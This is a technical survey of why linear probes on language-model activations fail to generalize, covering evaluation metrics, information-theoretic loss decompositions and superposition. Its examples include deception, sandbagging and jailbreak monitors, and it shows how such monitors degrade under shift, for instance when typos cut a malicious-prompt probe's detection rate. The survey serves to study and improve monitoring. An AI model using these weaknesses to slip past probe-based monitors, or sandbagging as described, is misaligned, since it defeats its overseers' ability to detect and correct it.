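# Why Probes for a Model's Internal Concepts Fail to Generalize

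## What a probe is and how its failure to generalize is measured

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled concept from the internal state of a neural network. To build one, researchers collect inputs, label each for the concept (true or false, honest or deceptive, harmful or harmless), run the network on them, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and fit the classifier to those numbers. The network does not change. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network's inner layers contain. Developers now also use them to monitor language models in use, because a linear probe adds almost no computation to running the model.

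A probe that is nearly perfect on new examples of the kind it was trained on often does much worse on examples of another kind, even though the label has the same name and the probe reads the same layer of the same model. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a typical case. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, five probes for detecting risk scored between 0.996 and 0.999 on data like their training data, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on a set of closely matched pairs.

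### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in probing experiments, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million numbers.

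A linear probe turns one such vector x into a score by a weighted sum:

s(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The weights w define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation along w raises the score, and moving it at right angles to w does not change the score. A detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an input. The designer has to pick a layer and, because the verdict usually concerns the whole text, a way of combining tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tried the last token, the average over tokens and a learned weighting, and found that the best choice varied with the behaviour and the data.

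The weights usually come from one of two recipes. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and searches for the w and b that make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The other recipe needs no search. It takes the mean activation of the positive examples, μ⁺, and subtracts the mean of the negative ones, μ⁻:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

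*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree even on clean data. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. A true sentence adds (1, 0) and a false one subtracts it. Independently, a long sentence adds (2, 2) and a short one subtracts it. The difference of means is then (2, 0), which is the direction of truth, yet it scores a long false sentence above a short true one. Logistic regression tends towards (1, −1) instead. This cancels out length, so every true sentence scores 1 and every false one −1. The classification is perfect, but the direction is 45 degrees away from the one along which truth is stored. Correcting the difference of means with the covariance of the training data can give it the same advantage, but Marks and Tegmark apply that correction only when the test data come from the same distribution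 as the training data.

Anyone with a model's weights can read every activation exactly, but the activations don't come with labels. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) describes the model's internal state as a long list of numbers "without a clear meaning". Probing therefore needs a labelling function from outside the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this requirement and warns that probes detect correlations.

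A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is labelled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers instead labelled the same pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, concept definition and dataset.

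### Ranking and thresholds

A probe's training data form its source distribution, and the different data it is later used on form a target distribution. How badly the probe fails on the target depends a good deal on how failure is measured.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to all of them doesn't change it. Other measures depend on the threshold, the score above which the probe flags an example. The detection rate is the share of positive examples flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of negative examples flagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of negatives not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average however rare the positives are. Because monitoring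 needs few false alarms, many papers fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, and report the detection rate at that point.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A deception probe scores four honest and four deceptive answers from its source distribution, and its designer sets the threshold at 4.5. The designer then applies the same probe and threshold to three different target distributions.

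| Data | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Target, scores shifted up | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 100% | 75% | 0.625 |
| Target, scores shifted down | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 25% | 0% | 0.625 |
| Target, order mixed | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.625 | 75% | 50% | 0.625 |

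When the scores shift up or down, the ranking is still perfect, and a new threshold (8 in one case, 1 in the other) separates the classes again. When the order is mixed, no threshold gives a balanced accuracy above 0.625. Balanced accuracy at the old threshold is the same for all three targets, so it can't be used to distinguish a misplaced threshold from a direction that no longer separates the classes.

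Real probes often show both problems. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means probes for rule violations and unsafe text from eleven datasets, leaving one out each time. AUROC on the omitted dataset averaged 0.728, compared with 0.849 for a probe built on that dataset. The threshold transferred far worse. When they used a single threshold across domains, meant to catch 95% of violations, the false positive rate rose to between 77 and 94%. They recommend reusing the direction but resetting the threshold for each domain. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), accordingly distinguishes the nominal false positive rate, which the designer meant to allow, from the realized rate, which occurs in use.

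AUROC can also stay nearly unchanged when detection at a low false positive rate gets much worse. It averages over all pairs of examples, whereas detection at a 1% false positive rate depends on how high the top-scoring 1% of harmless inputs score. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message in the test data of a probe for malicious prompts. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but detection at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Moving the threshold could not restore 97.4% detection at that false positive rate.

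A probe's detection rate at a fixed false positive rate also depends on how the threshold was set. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated a deception probe from Apollo Research that had a published detection rate of at least 96% at 1% false positives. They found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the rate was 73.2%.

### The three-way comparison

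A fall in AUROC from source to target does not yet show that the probe's direction is at fault, since the target may simply be harder. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts from across machine learning, explains this with photographs of wheat fields. Wheat heads are hard to tell apart where the plants stand close together. If fields in North America are denser than fields in Europe, a detector trained on European images will do worse there, but so might one trained on American images. The way to isolate the effect of the shift is to keep the test data fixed and change the training data. For probes, that calls for three measurements:

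- S→S, a source-trained probe on new source data;
- S→T, the same probe on target data;
- T→T, a target-trained probe on separate target data.

The whole loss then splits into two parts:

(S→S) − (S→T) = [(S→S) − (T→T)] + [(T→T) − (S→T)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the target is than the source for any probe of this type. The second measures how much performance the probe loses because it was trained on source data instead of target data. Marks and Tegmark call T→T an "oracle" baseline, and others call it a ceiling. Measuring it requires labelled target data, which developers often lack, and enough of it for a fair comparison with the source-trained probe.

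In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.606, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on sandbagging scored 0.869, even though it could use only 100 directions of variation taken from the role-playing data. They conclude that the information needed to detect sandbagging is present, but the direction learned from role-playing does not transfer.

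*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) used the comparison to tell whether a probe needs better data or its task cannot be done. The probes classified whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Probes trained on 590 conversations that another language model had written from a general description averaged 0.71 on six test sets. Training on the test distributions themselves gave 0.98, so nearly all of the shortfall came from the synthetic data.

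In both cases S→T is low and T→T is high. A linear probe can therefore read the label from the target activations, but the source-trained direction predicts it poorly. This pattern doesn't establish whether some other direction would work for both source and target, or whether each has its own. A high T→T also doesn't prove that the target-trained probe reads the concept, because the probe may score well by tracking a confounder, something that merely coincides with the concept in the target data.

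If S→T and T→T are both low, the probe fails even when trained on the target, so the choice of source data does not fully explain the failure. The model may store the concept in a form that no weighted sum recovers, or may not compute it at that layer. The labels may also be wrong, or there may be too few target examples. Training a more flexible probe on the target helps distinguish these causes. If S→T is well below 0.5, the direction still separates the classes, but in reverse order. High values for all three scores are the desired result, though a confounder that persists from source to target would also produce them.

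Without T→T, we can conclude much less. *The Entanglement Wall* reset its probes' thresholds using labelled target pairs and still found an error of 0.229 to 0.329. A misplaced threshold therefore cannot explain the whole failure, but according to the paper, its test does not identify the cause.

### From analysis tool to monitor

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). The word "probe" for a linear classifier on a network's layers comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because probes measure the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used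 image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained what they called diagnostic classifiers on networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. They used the classifiers to test hypotheses about what such a network keeps track of from step to step.

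Work of this kind flourished from 2016 to 2019. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Belinkov's main objection to such work was that researchers train the probe and the network separately, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Transfer to other data mattered less at this stage. A held-out portion of the same dataset was usually enough to test, for example, whether a layer encodes parts of speech.

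Researchers began to demand more of probes when they became interested in honesty, and then in monitoring. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that these classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes trained to identify high-stakes conversations, whose scores were well calibrated on some test sets and poorly calibrated on others. By 2026 Google had built probes for production, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. As Checkervarty notes, labelled conversations are scarce for exactly the concepts that a monitor should catch, so developers usually have a language model write the training data. A monitor trained this way has to work on a target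 distribution that differs from its training data as soon as it is deployed.

There are three possible explanations for why probes fail to generalize. The first is that the model stores the concept in a form that simple probes cannot read. If so, linear probes trained on the target data should also do poorly, and more flexible probes should do better. The second is that a usable direction exists but the training data lead the probe to a different one. In that case, better-chosen source data should close the gap. The third is that no single internal state matches the label. For example, "deception" may cover several unrelated states. Each kind of data could then have a good probe of its own, even though no one direction works for all of them.

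## Information that is present and information a probe can use

Information theory has separate measures for how much information activations contain about a label and how much of it a particular kind of probe can extract. Together, these measures split a source-trained probe's loss on target data into three parts, each with a different cause.

### What activations contain

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, in bits. For a label Y it is

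H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A label that is positive half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

This definition ignores how hard it is to work out Y from X. One consequence is the data-processing inequality, I(c(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function c, which means that applying a function to X can destroy information about the label Y but cannot add any.

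A network computes its activations from its input, so activations cannot hold more information about a label than the input text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that they do not hold less either, provided that no two sentences produce the same activations. In that case someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence S from the activations R. Recovery is itself a computation, so the inequality applies in both directions:

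I(S; Y) ≥ I(R; Y) ≥ I(S; Y)

The two quantities must be equal. On this view a perfect probe teaches us about language and nothing about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different prompts produce different activations, reasoning that a collision, where two prompts share the same activation, is extremely unlikely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for decoder-only language models, which compute each token's activation from that token and the ones before it. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough (real-analytic) that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, and they construct weights for which it is not zero. Random initialization therefore avoids collisions with probability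 one, and gradient descent does not create them. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no collisions, and they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's activations without error.

The proof concerns real numbers, but computers store activations with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. This seems to matter little in practice, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

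If a label depends only on the text so far, the activations almost certainly contain the information that determines it, whether or not the model has computed the concept. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". But containing information in this sense is a very weak property. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a code assigning each sentence its own arbitrary integer has the same mutual information with any label as a language model's activations do.

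A real probe also can't always extract the information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes for parts of speech in eleven languages, using activations from the language model BERT and a simpler embedding with one fixed vector per word. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the simpler embedding. Yet in Turkish, the best BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, compared with 0.23 bits for the simpler embedding. They attribute this to limited training data and call for a more rigorous definition of "ease of extraction."

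### Information for a limited predictor

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information in terms of a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability for every possible label, written f[x](y). It can also receive no input, written ∅. The family must satisfy a condition called "optional ignorance", which means that for any probabilities a predictor in the family can return, some predictor in the family returns those same probabilities for every input, including ∅. Linear probes meet this condition because, with all the weights set to zero, their output depends only on the constant b.

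A predictor that gives probability q to the correct label has a log loss of −log₂ q bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, 0.99 costs 0.014 bits, and 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach or approach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity without the input. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction that the input makes possible:

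I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

V-information is never negative, and it is zero if X and Y are independent. Enlarging the predictor family V never raises the V-entropy. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

The data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with the topic of the message. But a family of ordinary language-processing programs can predict the topic from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted text. Decryption adds no Shannon information, but it creates usable information because the programs in the family cannot decrypt the text themselves. The layers of a neural network can likewise make information usable by a linear probe without adding Shannon information.

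*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) estimates that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its own syntax tree. A probe built like one of BERT's attention heads (the components that combine information across tokens) could extract up to 28.0 bits from a trained network, while a more constrained version could extract only 23. The attention-style probe extracted far less from an untrained network with the same architecture. By the uniqueness argument, the information is present in the untrained network too, so training mainly made it usable.

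Hewitt and colleagues explain that training a probe searches the family for its best member, whose log loss on held-out data estimates the V-entropy. They treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the label. If a linear probe fails on the distribution it was trained on despite ample data, that is evidence against a linear encoding, but the information may still be present.

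Xu and colleagues also prove that a sample is enough to estimate V-information. Suppose that all log probabilities lie between −B and B. Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N samples differs from the true value by at most

4ℜ_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

Here ℜ_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples. For many families both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the bound. Simpler families have a smaller ℜ_N, which is a reason to use linear probes when labels are scarce.

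The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the samples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) states that the data used to find the best predictor and the data used to evaluate it must be identically distributed. A million source conversations can give a precise estimate of the usable information in the source distribution without bounding the same probe's loss on a target distribution.

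### A label that no linear probe can read

The exclusive-or of two bits shows how much the two measures can differ. Let a and b be independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | Label | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The label has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing both a and b removes all of it, so the mutual information between the label and the pair (a, b) is 1 bit.

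The linear usable information is 0. A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability. Its two positive cases have the scores w₁ + c and w₂ + c, and its two negative cases c and w₁ + w₂ + c. Both pairs average (w₁ + w₂)/2 + c. No choice of weights can raise the positives on average without raising the negatives equally. Because log loss is convex, the best the probe can do is to give every case a probability of one half, at a cost of 1 bit, the same as without any input. The difference of means is the zero vector, and every direction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. (A linear threshold can still classify three of the four cases correctly, so accuracy above chance does not guarantee usable information in this sense.)

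Now suppose the network also computes the product ab and stores it as a third coordinate. The label equals a + b − 2ab, which is a weighted sum of the three coordinates. The score k(a + b − 2ab − ½) is k/2 for positive cases and −k/2 for negative ones. As k grows, the log loss approaches zero, so the linear usable information is now 1 bit. The mutual information has not changed, because a and b already determine the product.

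A more flexible probe could compute the product itself and would not need the third coordinate. Whether the label is linearly accessible therefore depends on how much of the computation the network has already done.

### Three parts of the loss on target data

All these quantities can be defined on the target distribution, which a subscript T marks here. Let f_S be the source-trained probe, a member of the family V, and let L_T(f_S) be its average log loss on target data. Adding and subtracting the two entropies gives

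L_T(f_S) = H_T(Y|X) + [H_V,T(Y|X) − H_T(Y|X)] + [L_T(f_S) − H_V,T(Y|X)]

The three parts are

1. **irreducible loss**, the uncertainty that no predictor could remove;
2. **family loss**, the extra loss from restricting predictors to V;
3. **transfer loss**, the extra loss from using the source solution instead of the family's best solution for the target.

This follows from the definitions by arithmetic, without any assumption about how source and target are related. None of the parts can be negative, because f_S cannot do better than the best member of V, which cannot do better than the best of all predictors.

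An invented example has all three. Suppose activations consist of three bits, a, b and v. The true label is the exclusive-or of a and b, but annotators mislabel 11% of cases at random. The third bit, v, is a confounder. In the source it agrees with the recorded label 90% of the time, whatever a and b are, and in the target it is a coin toss. A linear probe gains nothing from a and b, so the best source-trained one relies on v alone. It gives a probability of 0.9 when v is 1 and 0.1 when v is 0, and its source loss is 0.47 bits. On the target:

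| Predictor | Log loss on target (bits) | Added part |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor | 0.50 | Irreducible loss, 0.50 |
| Best linear probe for the target | 1.00 | Family loss, 0.50 |
| Source-trained linear probe | 1.74 | Transfer loss, 0.74 |

The source-trained probe's loss is higher than the 1 bit from guessing, because the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label half the time. Training on source data without the confounder would remove the transfer loss. Removing the family loss requires a nonlinear probe, and removing the irreducible loss requires better annotation.

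These parts correspond only roughly to the three explanations for failed generalization. Family loss should be high if simple probes cannot decode the concept, either because the model encodes it nonlinearly or because of superposition (more concepts than dimensions, stored on overlapping directions). Transfer loss should be high if the probe learns the wrong direction from its training data, or if the label covers several unrelated states. Neither the identity nor the three-way comparison can distinguish these two causes.

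The three-way comparison can estimate some of the parts if researchers record log loss instead of AUROC. S→T gives the total loss. With enough target data, T→T gives irreducible and family loss together, and the difference between S→T and T→T is the transfer loss. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) made this kind of comparison for models that control robot arms. It trained linear probes for the positions of the arm and the object being handled, tested them on familiar scenes, applied them to altered scenes, and then trained new probes on the altered scenes. The results suggested that the information might still be accessible in the altered scenes but "misaligned" with the original probes, which describes transfer loss.

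Separating irreducible loss from family loss is harder. The log loss of any predictor on the target is an upper bound on the irreducible loss, so if a more flexible probe does better than a linear one, some of the linear probe's loss is family loss. If it does no better, the remaining loss may be irreducible, or the probe may still be too weak or have too little data. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a similar gap for the input text itself. Each set of activations comes from exactly one text, but that text is hard to compute efficiently.

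Transfer loss also includes the error caused by misplaced thresholds, which AUROC ignores. Suppose the invented deception probe whose scores shifted up by 3 still uses its old threshold when converting scores to probabilities, with σ(score − 4.5). Its log loss on that target is then 1.04 bits, slightly worse than guessing. Resetting the threshold to 8 cuts the loss to 0.18 bits. Because the classes are perfectly separable, all 1.04 bits are transfer loss, even though the probe's direction is right.

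### When the target itself carries less information

Irreducible loss can account for the entire fall in a probe's score. Garg (2026) demonstrates this in *How High Is 0.6?*, using a setting where the best possible score is known exactly. Garg trained small transformers, the largest with 794,000 parameters, to do meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies. Each input lists the effects that several studies estimated and the sampling variance of each estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the model has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies, which the input does not state. Garg probed the activations for the logarithm of the total weight.

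Because this target is a number, Garg measured R², the share of its variance that a predictor explains. Xu and colleagues show that the R² of linear regression, multiplied by the target's variance, is a special case of V-information. Garg compared each probe with a floor, the best R² from simple inputs alone (here the sampling variances), and a ceiling, the best R² from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom. Garg then shifted the data so that sampling noise dominated instead of real differences between studies.

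| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third because the noisier data contained less information about the quantity it was meant to predict, although the drop looks like a failure to generalize. With the three parts measured in variance instead of bits, the total unexplained share rose from 0.36 to 0.60. The share that no predictor could explain rose from 0.18 to 0.53, while family and transfer loss together fell from 0.18 to 0.07.

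The model's own predictions got worse for other reasons. Their error rose from within 3% of an ideal statistician's error to between 2.1 and 2.6 times that error, even though the activations carried a similar share of the available information.

Nobody can compute such a ceiling for "deception" in real conversations. Irreducible loss could come from inconsistent labels, or from labels that depend on text the model has not yet generated. Garg therefore set the ceiling to 1 for published probes of language models and estimated only the floor, mostly from counts of short sequences of characters and words. The floor instead helps determine whether a high T→T score shows anything beyond what can be predicted from the wording alone.

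Published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored 0.94 to 0.98, against a baseline of 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations had been written to reveal those attributes, so the scores do not show whether the model represents them. In the Othello network, a classifier that was given who had placed each disc, but ignored all later flips, was 80% accurate at telling black, white and empty squares apart, compared with 74% for the linear probe. Truth probes did better than a text-only classifier when both had to transfer to a different kind of statement. Garg trained a text-only classifier on statements comparing numbers, and it scored at chance (0.49) on Spanish–English translations. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, which the wording cannot explain.

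### Other measures of ease of extraction

Control tasks are the oldest of the other methods compared here for measuring how easily a probe can extract a label from activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, kept it fixed across sentences, and trained probes to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing which label goes with each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

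Pimentel and colleagues object that memorization is a legitimate part of knowing a language, and that a probe should not be penalized for it. Selectivity has a different limitation as a test of generalization, because it exposes probes that have learned arbitrary associations but can miss probes that rely on a confounder the network encodes, such as text length. A probe that tracks length could be highly selective and still fail on data where length no longer correlates with the label.

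A control task can rule out a confounder that the researcher has thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would yield a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control probes therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

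Description-length probing measures how hard the labels are for a probe to learn, as well as the probe's final accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has activations and labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In their "online" version, she sends a first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next, larger block. They retrain after each block until Bob has all the labels. Labels that a probe can learn from few examples have a short code. On one layer of the language model ELMo, accuracy was only modestly higher for real parts of speech (97.3%) than for Hewitt and Liang's random ones (89.4%), but the code was 115 kilobits for the real labels and 717 for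 the random ones.

A short code does not rule out a confounder either. If a simple confounder matches the label throughout the source data, a probe learns the confounder from few examples, which makes the code short.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define a measure of information that depends on the amount of training data. Their Bayesian mutual information is how much an input improves the predictions of an agent that starts with given beliefs and has seen a given dataset. Unlike V-information, it can be negative. Suppose two fair coin tosses are independent, but the agent believes they match with probability two thirds. Its expected log loss in predicting the second toss is 1 bit without seeing the first and 1.085 bits after seeing it, so the information is −0.085 bits. A probe trained on source data can similarly do worse on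 a changed target by relying on a relationship that no longer holds. The paper shows that Bayesian mutual information approaches V-information as data accumulate, but this result assumes that the dataset and the test cases come from the same distribution and that some technical conditions hold.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing time can extract from a dataset. The definition uses the program that, among all those that run within the time limit, minimizes its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the expected number of encoding bits is the time-bounded entropy. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal time-bounded entropy because no fast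 observer can find the pattern, even though a short program produced it. Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity correlates with how well models generalize out of distribution (OOD), since a model can reuse the structure it has learned. Of the measures compared here, epiplexity is the most closely related to transfer. But it is a tool for choosing training data, and they state that it is "not a guarantee of OOD generalization to specific tasks".

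None of these measures guarantees transfer, and a theorem suggests why such a guarantee is hard to obtain. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, consider shifts that change which inputs occur but leave the best prediction for each input unchanged. They ask when every predictor that is optimal on the source must also be optimal on the target. This requires that some predictor be optimal on both distributions and that the representation take the same set of values in both.

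Raw activations fail the second condition because they preserve all the information. Different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so if the source and target share no prompts, they share no activations. An unrestricted predictor could then be perfect on the source and arbitrary on the target. A linear probe fitted to the source does give a definite prediction for new activations, but many directions can separate the same source data, and they may give different predictions on the target.

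## The view that simple probes cannot read how concepts are stored

A layer with d dimensions can have only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. Many researchers think that language models rely on it too.

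The first explanation for why probes fail is based on superposition. If the directions that represent different concepts overlap, a probe for one concept also responds to others. The probe may learn a direction that happens to avoid this interference in the source data, then fail on target data that combine concepts differently or at different strengths. Better training data would not help because no single direction works on all data, but a more flexible decoder could still recover the concept.

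### Representation without accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. They call any property of the input that has a numerical strength a feature. Linear representation is a claim about storage. It means that an activation x is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

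x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input (zero if the feature is absent) and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility is a claim about reading. It means that every feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose score bᵢ · x stays within a small error ε of zᵢ. Putting the sum into the score gives

bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ), summing over all j other than i

The first term is the signal, and the second is interference from the other features.

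A linear probe can isolate a feature if the probe vector is at right angles to the directions of the other features, even if the feature directions aren't at right angles to each other. This is how logistic regression cancelled out sentence length in Marks and Tegmark's example. If there are at most d features and their directions are linearly independent, suitable probe vectors always exist, so linear representation implies linear accessibility, but this implication doesn't hold with more than d features.

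### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two coordinates and a network stores three features along (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), with at most one active at a time. A probe has to detect the middle feature. If every active feature has strength 1, a linear probe that flags coordinate sums above 1.2 is always right, because the sum is 1.42 for the middle feature and 1 for the other two.

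Now suppose the strengths range from 0.5 to 2. The first feature at strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0), and the third produces (0, 2). The midpoint between them is (1, 1), which the middle feature produces at strength 1.41. A linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends. If the probe correctly scores (2, 0) and (0, 2) below its threshold, it also scores (1, 1) below the threshold and misses the middle feature. This holds for any weights and any threshold, so no linear probe can do the task, however much data it is trained on.

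The angle of the activation still identifies the feature at any strength, since it is 0 degrees for the first feature, 45 for the middle one and 90 for the third. A very simple nonlinear decoder can detect the middle feature by taking the smaller of the two coordinates, which is at least 0.35 when that feature is active and 0 when one of the others is.

If all strengths in the range are equally common, and so are the two outer features, the probe trained at strength 1 detects 77% of the positives and flags 53% of the negatives. Its AUROC is 0.74, the best any linear direction can achieve on this target. S→T and T→T are therefore equally low, as this explanation predicts. This failure begins once the strongest activations are about 1.41 times as strong as the weakest.

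*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) would call this non-linear superposition, because only a non-linear decoder can recover the feature. A model can have more features than dimensions without it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A probe for one feature scores lower when either of the others is active, so a linear threshold detects each feature at every strength, as long as only one is active. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel to zero, and no decoder, linear or not, can tell that input from one where no feature is active.

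Training may favour the helpful arrangements. In the networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, features that seldom occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. But an overlap that helps on familiar data can also make a decoder fail to generalize. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may lie in similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to read. This overlap does not help a decoder recognize "Christmas in July".

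### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs if every one of m features must be readable whenever at most k are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the answers are

- for nonlinear decoders, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, a classical result from the field of compressed sensing;
- for linear probes, k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

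The k² arises because interference from active features adds up. If every probe vector overlaps every other feature's direction by less than ε/k, then k active features together cause an error of less than ε. Random directions can achieve this, but keeping all overlaps among m directions below μ takes about 4 ln(m)/μ² dimensions. Setting μ to ε/k makes this about 4k² ln(m)/ε².

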